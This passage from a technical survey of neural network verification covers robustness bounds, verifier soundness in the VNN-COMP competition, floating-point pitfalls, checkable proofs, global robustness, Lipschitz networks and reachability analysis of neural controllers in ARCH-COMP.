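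E-Globe searches for such inputs with an optimiser that represents each ReLU exactly. It writes the ReLU's input as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is 0, and takes p as the output. At most one of them can be positive, so p equals ReLU(p − q). The optimiser may stop at a local minimum, but the value it finds is still a true output of the network and therefore an upper bound on the minimum. β-CROWN supplies the lower bounds, and branch and bound narrows the gap between the two. The search ends when the lower bound proves the specification, when the optimiser finds a counterexample, or when the gap is smaller than a set tolerance.

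In the experiments, bounds loosened quickly as the region grew. On ten images of handwritten digits, α-CROWN's lower bound missed the true minimum by 0.47 on average when each pixel could change by 0.01, and by 35.5 when each could change by 0.1. A tenfold increase in radius therefore made the bound 76 times looser. E-Globe's upper bound missed by 0.0004 and 0.43 at the same radii, so almost all of the gap between the two bounds came from the lower one. An upper bound can't prove a specification, so these figures don't make E-Globe a better prover than α-CROWN.

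Mixed-integer programming took an average of 161 seconds per image at the larger radius, compared with 1.4 seconds for E-Globe's upper bound. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, many of the mixed-integer runs reached their limit of 2,500 seconds. The full system's reported speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times is less certain, because it depends on the tolerance and the reported comparison uses a single hard image. E-Globe is also formally incomplete, because it can stop while the threshold still lies in a small gap between its lower and upper bounds.

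Memory is a separate limit. A hidden layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and CROWN stores further matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the work over two GPUs. One, which divided both the weights and CROWN's matrices, cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To avoid constant communication between the GPUs, though, their program used plain intervals for some hidden layers. For the deepest test network, this moved the lower bound by 792, so the bound was still sound but too loose to be useful.

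Their other approach divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. They used it to obtain a complete proof for one problem on the larger CIFAR-100 network. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and this approach doesn't divide them. Extra GPUs can make room for a larger network or more simultaneous cases, but they don't reduce the number of cases a proof requires.

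### When "verified" does not mean proved

The 2025 organisers scored the competition twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it broke the specification when they ran it again. Under the lenient rule, they allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, because some inputs broke a specification on one machine's hardware but not on another's, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. They penalised 62 answers under the strict rule and 495 under the lenient one. Of those 495, 437 came from SobolBox, which infers "verified" from a large sample of inputs. Its developer describes such verdicts as unsound.

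Under the strict rule, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, came top on CIFAR-100 by reporting 190 of the 200 specifications as verified. But α,β-CROWN had returned counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 specifications had received both verdicts. The lenient rule penalised NNV for exactly 19, and its score fell from 1,900 points to −1,140. NNV's toolkit includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the contradictions.

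Some disputes of this kind are borderline, because a tolerance slightly changes the specification and both tools can be right. But in the competition's version of *SoundnessBench*, all 50 specifications are false by construction, so a tool that reports any of them as verified is wrong. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to each, while NeuralSAT reported 12 as verified and CORA reported 18. The strict rule gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for these wrong answers because their rivals' counterexamples didn't count against them.

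Rounding can also produce a false proof, because the verifier's own arithmetic may push a bound slightly past its true value. The usual remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and PyRAT's developers say that their tool is safe against rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. That doesn't protect against rounding in the deployed network, which Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU:

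SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that SoftSign never decreases, even though the running program violates this property.

The alternative is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. For now, tools that model the arithmetic faithfully are likely to fail on a whole network, and those that can handle one mostly reason about an idealised version of it.

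### Proofs that a second program can check

Checking a verifier's entire code is usually infeasible, but a much simpler program can check a proof that the verifier produces. The proofs that Isac and colleagues study have the same tree structure as the search. Each branching point records a split on a ReLU, and each leaf contains multipliers showing that its linear constraints contradict one another. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution.

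The proof for the worked example has one split and two leaves. Suppose some x gives g(x) < −0.1. If x ≥ 0, then g(x) = 0.5x, and multiplying x ≥ 0 by 0.5 gives g(x) ≥ 0, which contradicts the assumption. If x ≤ 0, then g(x) = −1.5x, and multiplying x ≤ 0 by −1.5 gives g(x) ≥ 0, the same contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the split covers every case and do the multiplication and addition.

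In practice, proofs are very large. A list of multipliers has one entry for each equation in the encoding. A network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs has 605 equations in the encoding that Isac and colleagues use, so a full list of 8-byte numbers takes about 4.8 kilobytes, and the lists for a million leaves would take about 4.8 gigabytes. The verifier also stores lemmas, which are tighter bounds that it deduces. Each lemma needs its own proof, though many lemmas turn out to be irrelevant to the final result.

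Isac and colleagues remove irrelevant lemmas from a proof by working backwards. When the verifier closes a leaf of its search tree by deriving a contradiction, their algorithm finds the lemmas on which the contradiction depends, then the lemmas on which those depend, and deletes the rest. It also looks for lemmas that the argument uses but doesn't need. Across their benchmarks, the best version of the algorithm reduced average proof size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to the verifier's running time. Proof size can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so even an 82% reduction can leave a large proof.

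A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier's search, but it does not account for rounding in the deployed program. Only a few research efforts have produced such proofs for neural networks. Kaulen and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, and the 2026 rules still gave full points for a "verified" result without a proof.

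## Can a guarantee cover the whole input space?

Local robustness proofs cover only small regions around chosen images, usually far apart. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from each test image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to its nearest neighbour. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), even the closest pair differs by 0.33 in some pixel. Regions that allow each pixel to change by up to 0.05 touch only if their centres are within 0.1 of each other, so none of them touch, and a newly written digit will almost certainly lie outside them all.

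### Certifying many small regions together

The most direct way to add breadth is to certify more images and share the work among them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, BaVerLy, is sound and complete and handles similar images in small batches. It bounds each image's region separately through the early layers, then analyses the remaining layers once for the whole batch. By that point, images with the same label tend to produce similar values. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes one suspect image, checks it alone and continues with the rest. In a test on 100 images, it took 1.4 hours to determine whether each of the 98 correctly classified images was robust. Drawing one box around several images at the input proved at most two images from the same set robust in ten hours, because such a box also contains many images that resemble none of the originals.

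On networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLUs, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking images one by one. In the best case, it cut the time from 24 hours to 6. But it still took 12 hours to check 100 images of mixed digits on a network with 5,704 ReLUs. At that rate, a million images would take nearly 14 years.

An older approach, shared certificates, stores parts of proofs for later use. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. A template is a box of neuron values at some layer k for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the required label. For a new problem, the verifier computes bounds up to layer k, and if they fit inside the template, the proof is finished. If every layer takes equally long to verify, this can speed up verification of an L-layer network by a factor of at most L/k. With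 seven layers and a template at layer 2, the limit is 3.5, even if every problem fits the template and checking the fit takes no time.

In practice, many problems don't fit a template. A ReLU that is unstable in one problem must also be unstable in any template that covers that problem. Suppose 40 problems each have five unstable ReLUs in a layer of 200. If they are the same five, one template can cover all 40 problems with only five unstable ReLUs. If no two problems share an unstable ReLU, all 200 are unstable in the template, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that the share of ReLUs that stay stable across problems largely explains when reuse works. With templates at fixed layers, verification ran up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and as much as 14% slower on others. Their tool first tests a sample of problems and drops the templates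 if they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as using templates at fixed layers.

Those tests used up to 75,000 problems per image, but only ten images per network, and the problems differed in which pixels could change, so a high rate of reuse doesn't carry over to a new image. Shared certificates also rely on incomplete verification. On one set of 88 correctly classified digits, the kind of verifier they build on could prove 56 robust, while BaVerLy showed that 69 were. Both approaches reduce the computation needed for each region, but covering the space would still take an astronomical number of regions.

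### Robustness as a property of pairs

Global robustness does away with the list of chosen images. For a network f with one numerical output, it requires that

∀x, x′ ∈ X: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here X is the whole input space and ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest difference between x and x′ in any single coordinate. Any two inputs anywhere in X that differ by at most ε must give outputs that differ by at most δ.

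For a classifier, the obvious counterpart is that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label. No classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy this. If we blend an image labelled "3" into one labelled "8" in 100 equal steps, no pixel changes by more than 0.01 in any step, but the label has to change at some step. The images before and after that step violate the requirement for ε = 0.01, and a finer blend produces a violation for any smaller ε.

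Inputs near a decision boundary therefore need an exemption. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, base theirs on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest:

∀x, x′ ∈ X: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and margin(x) ≥ c ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

The goal is to find the smallest c that makes this true, called the minimal globally robust bound. The lower it is, the more inputs the guarantee covers.

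Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found that networks that seem secure can fail a definition of this kind, because it does not allow a confident "3" to turn into a barely confident "8". Their version requires the labels to agree only if the network is confident about both inputs, which makes sense if a person reviews the uncertain cases. A network that gives every input the same label is robust under any of these definitions, so global robustness does not show whether the labels are right.

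### Two copies of one network

To compare two inputs, a verifier can analyse two copies of the network side by side, one reading x and the other x′. This doubles the number of ReLUs and so squares the maximum number of cases. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, reduce the work by also tracking the difference between the copies at every neuron. An example from Wang and colleagues' extended abstract is small enough to do by hand:

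h₁ = ReLU(a + 0.5b), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5a + b), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and each can change by up to 0.1. If the verifier bounds the copies separately, h₁, h₂ and the output each lie between 0 and 1.5 in both copies. These bounds allow the two outputs to differ by as much as 1.5. Tracking the differences between the copies gives a much tighter bound. The sum inside h₁ can change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and so can the sum inside h₂. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2. The bound is too high because h₁ rises by 0.15 only if b increases, while h₂ falls by 0.15 only if b decreases.

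The table shows results for networks that predict fuel consumption (the first four rows, with ε = 0.001) and one that classifies digits (ε = 2/255). Where no exact answer was available, the researchers used an attack to find the largest change they could.

| Hidden ReLUs | Largest change in output | Time for exact answer | Certified bound | Time for bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0583 | 0.1 seconds | 0.0657 | 0.3 seconds |
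| 16 | 0.0496 | 0.8 seconds | 0.0653 | 1 second |
| 32 | 0.0481 | 74 seconds | 0.0673 | 5 seconds |
| 64 | At least 0.0452 | Over 24 hours | 0.0731 | 50 seconds |
| 5,824 | At least 0.519 | Not available | 1.521 | 3.5 hours |

The times for computing the exact value are for mixed-integer programming. Reluplex needed 8 hours for 16 ReLUs. Where the exact value is known, the certified bound is 13–40% too high. For the largest network, the bound is nearly three times the value the attack found, and the true value could be anywhere between them.

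Wang and colleagues also used such a bound to check a simulated car that follows another by camera. They certified that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 shifts the network's distance estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives a total of 0.1298, and they used an invariant set to show that the car stays safe if the total error is within 0.14. But 0.0730 is only the largest ordinary error in their dataset, and the proof would not apply if an unseen image produced one above 0.0832. In over 1,000 minutes of simulation, the total error stayed within 0.14. When they allowed pixel changes of 10/255, about 17% of simulations reached an unsafe state.

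For classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, uses mixed-integer programming to approach the minimal bound from above and below. It reduces the computation by using what is known about the change to the input. For example, if a black square covers part of an image, the covered pixels can only get darker. The input to a first-layer neuron with positive weights on those pixels can then only fall, so if its ReLU is inactive for the original image, it is also inactive for the altered one. On networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and a three-hour limit, VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds were 1.9 percentage points apart on average, measured against the highest margin the network can reach. Marabou's were 154.7 points apart, and its upper bounds were often above 100%, too high for the guarantee to cover any input.

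Two tools from 2026 handle larger networks by approximating. Athavale and colleagues' TwoSafe propagates an over-approximation of both copies of the network and a separate one of the difference between them. It handled networks with up to 561 inputs and either 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50. The earlier tool for this kind of property had reached 15 ReLUs.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which applies branch and bound to the differences between the copies. It considers separately the cases where a neuron's input is higher in the first copy and where it is lower. Without this split, the straight-line bounds include impossible cases in which a ReLU's output falls as its input rises. On 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, a fast method without splitting solved 115, and SABRE solved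 another 204 within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Splitting on individual ReLUs instead added fewer than 100, although it did better than SABRE on one set of image networks. SABRE is incomplete because knowing which copy has the higher value doesn't determine whether the ReLU is active in either copy.

Its "global" results for image networks also cover only a small region, because X was a box around a single image in which each pixel could vary by at most 12/256. X came from the system's operating ranges only for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where the two stages together solved 109 of 230 problems.

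### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Instead of measuring a finished network's sensitivity, designers can limit it from the start. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂

where ‖x − x′‖₂ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose that a classifier with two labels chooses between them by the sign of f. If f(x) = 0.6 and K = 2, the label can't change until f has fallen by 0.6, which takes a move of at least 0.3. In general, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K.

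With more labels, what matters is the difference between the top score and each of the others. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. When the list moves a distance d, one score can fall by d/√2 while another rises by d/√2, so their difference changes by at most √2·d. The label therefore stays the same within

radius = margin(x)/(√2·L)

For L = 1 and a margin of 0.71, the radius is about 0.5. In an image with 3,072 colour values, this radius allows one value to change by half its range, or all values by about two brightness levels out of 255.

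Rearranging the formula gives a form of global robustness: every input with a margin above √2·L·ε keeps its label within distance ε. This is Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's condition with straight-line distance and c just above √2·L·ε. Once L is known, no search over pairs is necessary. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that certifying an input takes only the single forward pass that produces its label.

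A deployed system can therefore compute a radius for every new input and reject those whose radius is too small, for instance by passing them to a person. The check still works if an attacker has already altered the input. If the received image has a radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the network gives the original image the same label.

A good value for L is hard to find. According to *LiST* (2026), computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so designers usually multiply the constants of the layers, which gives an upper bound. This bound can be extremely loose. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius about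 a million times too small.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does any sequence of them. But an ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, and the usual remedies are slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each weight matrix by another orthogonal matrix at every step, which keeps it orthogonal. Training steps are small, so a short series approximates the multiplier well, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

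They also had to replace the usual image filters, which combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a filter on a single channel with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. Their network therefore mixes information across the image by shifting parts of it.

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and fitted even small datasets poorly. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On the large photo dataset ImageNet, LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

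These networks still give up some accuracy for robustness. Two images with different labels can both have a certified radius of r only if they are at least 2r apart, because otherwise their certified regions would overlap. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) controls this tradeoff by scaling the scores during training. The scaling factor determines how much training favors widening margins that are already positive over correcting mistakes. Scaling a finished network's scores doesn't change its certificates, because the margin and the constant grow by the same factor.

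### Mapping the safe inputs

Engineers can also work out in advance which inputs are safe. An ordinary verifier returns "violated" whether a network fails in a tiny part of the region or across most of it. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) poses the problem of finding the complete set of inputs on which a specification holds. Engineers could then retrain the network on the inputs where it fails, or switch to a backup controller for those inputs.

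An exact method can use any complete verifier to check whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. In one of the paper's examples, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the safe set consists of two rectangles, one covering half of the square and the other about 12%.

The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT formula, rather than deciding whether one exists. Boxes also fit slanted boundaries badly. If the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is diagonal, the boxes along it contain both kinds of input however small they get, so the method needs a minimum box size. After ten halvings of each of two inputs, a diagonal boundary still passes through 1,024 boxes, which make up 0.1% of the area. With five inputs and the same number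 of halvings of each, a boundary that stretches across the whole region passes through at least 2^40 (about a trillion) boxes.

Marzari and colleagues calculated exactly how much of the input region was safe for a network with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. The calculation took 234 minutes, and the answer was 79.1%. Their sampling method took 0.4 seconds and returned 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the region, but its guarantee allows a small fraction of each box to be unsafe. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, they compared the sampling method only with another sampling estimate.

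### Noise and unseen inputs

Most points in the space of possible images look like television static, and no camera would ever produce them. Verifying the whole space may therefore use most of the computation on inputs that don't matter. It can also give a weaker guarantee for the inputs that do matter, because a single image of static that the network labels confidently, next to a decision boundary, is enough to raise the threshold c for every other input.

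Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's results suggest how large this effect can be. For a digit classifier with 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.05, the minimal bound was 57–58% of the highest possible margin. When they searched 70,000 images from the dataset, the highest margin at which they found a change of label was only 26%. The inputs that raise the bound to 57% are therefore mostly, and perhaps entirely, outside the dataset. For rotations of 10 degrees on a network with 550 neurons, the bound was at least 80%, but the highest margin of any image in the dataset was only 30%, so a guarantee with that threshold covers none of those images.

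They reply that restricting the proof to meaningful images would require a formal definition of a meaningful image, which generally doesn't exist. No one can list the images a system will receive, either. The 26% figure describes the images the researchers already had, and a new digit, a dirty lens or an attacker could produce something between 26% and 57%. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that to prove a car won't crash in the next three seconds, a verifier has to allow for images the camera hasn't taken yet.

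A rough description of plausible inputs can reduce the problem. For their car, Wang and colleagues gave each pixel its own lower and upper limit, which excludes some of the static but keeps every combination of pixel values within those limits. The problem is much smaller for a controller with a few inputs, such as speed and distance, because most combinations within their operating ranges could occur in practice.

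For images, the Lipschitz approach looks the most practical of these methods. It checks each photograph using that photograph's own margin, and nobody has to decide beforehand which images are meaningful. It has two drawbacks. Its constant must hold for random noise as well as photographs, which may make every radius smaller than necessary, and nobody knows in advance how many inputs will pass the check in use.

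## How far ahead can the behaviour of a neural controller be traced?

The proofs so far cover a single output of a network. A closed-loop verifier checking five seconds of a drone's flight at ten decisions a second has to follow every allowed starting state through 50 decisions. The states the drone could be in at a given time make up its reachable set. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial on control that computing this set exactly is generally intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation. If it contains no unsafe state at any step, the drone is safe over the whole horizon.

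### Repeating a single step

The basic method starts with a box containing all the initial states. Bound propagation gives a range for the controller's outputs over that box. The verifier then applies the equations of motion to the box and the output range, and encloses the result in a new box, which contains every state the system could reach after one step. It repeats this from each new box until the horizon ends. By induction, each box contains every state reachable at its step, so the whole sequence is sound. When a box overlaps the unsafe states, the verdict is "unknown", because the system may never reach any state in the overlap.

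Tracking only the range of each variable loses information here, as it does inside a network. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, the next state is x + u, and the controller outputs u = −0.5x, so the car halves its distance from the centre at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a verifier that adds the two ranges gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is about 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width. A verifier that keeps u as an expression in x, as CROWN does, gets x + u = 0.5x and therefore the correct range of −0.5 to 0.5 after the first step.

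Early closed-loop verifiers combined network verifiers with existing tools for physical systems. They often had large over-approximation errors, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Shen and Chou (2026) note in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that later tools of this kind typically still pass plain intervals between the two parts. Their tool, DiffReach, keeps linear expressions throughout. At each decision, it bounds the controller's output with CROWN. It then holds that output constant and follows the motion in short time steps until the next decision, because the machine could pass through an unsafe state between decisions.

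### The wrapping effect

Even if a verifier handles the controller and the dynamics perfectly, the shape of the sets it uses can make a proof fail. Suppose the initial states form a square with sides of length 2, centred on the origin, and the system rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step. The true set never grows. After one step, though, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length 2√2. A verifier that stores only upright boxes must treat this whole box as reachable. The next step rotates the larger box by 45 degrees, and the new enclosure has sides of length 4.

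| Steps | Side of the true square | Side of the upright box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 64 |

The side grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so after ten steps it is 32 times as long and the area is 1,024 times as large. The true set after ten steps is the original square, because the ten rotations add up to one and a quarter full turns. The growth of the computed set is called the wrapping effect.

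One remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. Cutting each side into n parts makes every piece n times narrower, but each piece still grows 32-fold in ten steps, so together the pieces span 1 + 31/n times the true width. Reducing this to twice the true width requires n = 31, which means 961 pieces in two dimensions and about 890 million in six.

### Sets that turn and bend

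A better remedy is to store a shape that can turn. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₖgₖ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₖ are its generators. The square has two generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1). To turn the square, the verifier turns the two generators, and the result is exact after any number of steps. Nonlinear dynamics still cause errors, because the verifier has to replace each curved function with a simpler one plus an error term, and every error term adds generators. Tools keep the list manageable by merging generators from time to time, which enlarges the set again.

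CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the αs. For example, a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the arc formed by the points (α, α²) for α between −1 and 1. An ordinary zonotope that contains this arc must also contain the area between the arc and the straight line joining its ends. Taylor models, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use for the physical motion, store a polynomial and an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error.

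Both representations need polynomials that stay accurate over an entire set of states. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that a Taylor expansion, the usual choice, matches a function closely at one point and less well further away. Their example is 1/(1 + 25x²) for x from −1 to 1. The Taylor series around 0 converges only when x is within 0.2 of 0, so adding terms makes the bound over the full interval worse. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the function's true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree spreads its error over the whole interval and gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

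Controllers that switch smoothly but sharply between two modes cause the same problem, and it is worst where the controller is about to switch. Xie and Alanwar proved that a Taylor expansion can certify sets only up to a certain width, however high its degree, whereas the width that Chebyshev polynomials can certify grows in proportion to their degree. The choice makes no difference when the dynamics are polynomial, since neither method then has to approximate anything.

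Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact reachable sets for systems built from ReLUs. Like the mixed-integer encoding, their hybrid zonotopes give each unstable ReLU a two-valued variable, so a single object covers both of its cases. The number of unstable ReLUs grows with the starting set, the network and the number of steps, and checking the final set may require considering every combination of the variables' values. Users can therefore cap the number of two-valued variables, which keeps the ReLUs with the largest potential error exact and replaces the rest with the triangle described earlier. The method also requires the machine to be modelled by a ReLU network, so its exact sets are exact only for that learned model.

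### Tracing back to the starting state

Boxes grow needlessly because each new box discards how its states depend on earlier ones. Symbolic tracing preserves this dependence by expressing the state at step t in terms of the starting state. For the rotating square, it would combine ten turns into a single quarter turn and draw one box at the end, which would fit the square exactly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the step-by-step method "concrete" and this one "symbolic".

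The drawback is that the verifier has to reason about t copies of the controller and the dynamics together. In Shen and Chou's tests over ten steps, bounding all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets but took about 100 times as long as DiffReach's step-by-step method. Part of the difference in time may come from the software rather than the method.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues combined the two approaches in a verifier called CLIPPER. It first computes a range for every quantity step by step through the horizon, which takes little computation. If the ranges at some step fail the specification, CLIPPER recomputes that step's bounds in terms of the starting state. If the bounds are still too loose, it uses branch and bound. Ordinary input splitting divides only the starting set, but CLIPPER can also divide the set of states at a later step. When both methods used 96 pieces,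 CLIPPER's splitting reduced the volume of the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 on the two benchmarks they tested.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Eight of the specifications hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. For the four that don't, it computed reachable sets, which they counted as solving the problem. By that count, CLIPPER solved ten problems, CORA eight and immrax seven. No tool solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problem. CLIPPER stores reachable sets as boxes, and they suspect that the resulting wrapping effect explains why CORA was faster on problems where a vehicle turns. On a model of a turning car, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER 79, while two older tools that use mixed-integer programming took 66 minutes and four and a half hours.

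Most of the error in these problems came from the physics rather than the network. Only seven of the 500 ReLUs in the car's controller were unstable in the first pass, and CLIPPER did not split on a neuron in any of the 12 problems. In image classification, by contrast, unstable ReLUs are the main difficulty.

The network becomes a difficulty again when the controller works from camera images. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system whose state consists only of the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. In the model, a second network replaces the camera and generates images from the distance. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the states into 10,000 cells and could combine at most three decisions into one problem. Their method left 3,868 cells undecided after 374 hours of GPU time. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, some by simple arithmetic about stopping distances,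 and left 2,752.

### What current tools can prove

The broadest comparison for continuous motion comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" that doesn't rank its entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural controllers. It covers 12 benchmarks and four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), which ran on the same hardware. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, so they were all much smaller than the image networks that verifiers analyse in isolation.

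The table lists how long each of three tools took to verify the full starting set and, where the report gives it, the number of pieces.

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 seconds | 6 | 50 | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller), 1 second | 4 | 20 | Not verified | 67 seconds, 225 pieces | 825 seconds, 72 pieces |
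| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | 12 | 50 | 33 seconds | 3,466 seconds, 1,024 pieces | Not verified |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | 4 | 40 | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| CartPole, 10 seconds | 4 | 500 | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |

The quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Six of its 12 state variables, its position and velocity in three directions, can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved this for the full starting set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004. That range is 100 times narrower for each variable, so the starting set has a trillionth of the volume. JuliaReach took about ten seconds on this smaller set, so covering the original set with boxes of that size would take more than 300,000 years, although somewhat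 larger boxes might also have worked.

Much of CORA's lead on the quadrotor probably comes from using polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the motion, but no representation was best on every problem. On the double pendulum, CORA's sets were too loose, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach succeeded by splitting the starting set.

In CartPole, a cart balances a pole and must hold it almost perfectly still from the eighth second to the tenth. The controller makes 50 decisions a second, so the proof must cover 500 decisions over the ten seconds. CORA succeeded after cutting each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent decisions make the over-approximation worse.

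They attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to its specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. In one corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the margin is less than 2% even before the controller's first decision. JuliaReach proved the specification in seven seconds with the range of starting velocities halved, which reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198. The narrow margin may not be the only obstacle, since CORA's reachable sets grew out of control on the full problem even though simulated runs looked stable.

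Disproving a specification is much easier, because one bad run is enough. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each refuted the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables, in under seven seconds. Simulations contain small numerical errors, so CORA and JuliaReach also compute a sound enclosure around the bad run to confirm that the violation is real.

The verdicts also depend on how the model treats time, so a proof for one treatment doesn't carry over to another, even when the network and the machine are the same. On a single pendulum, three tools proved that the controller works when it makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. Immrax, which models the controller as adjusting its output continuously, found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found one after replacing the continuous motion with jumps 0.05 seconds apart. On a quadrotor, CORA verified the continuous motion but not the version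 with jumps.

The tools could settle almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025. The clearest improvement was in speed. New software libraries cut JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

ARCH-COMP's navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and finish in a goal region. The first was trained on individual states with standard reinforcement learning. The second was trained on small sets of states, and its weights were adjusted according to the outputs for each entire set.

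| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds, 640 pieces | 22 seconds, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 seconds |
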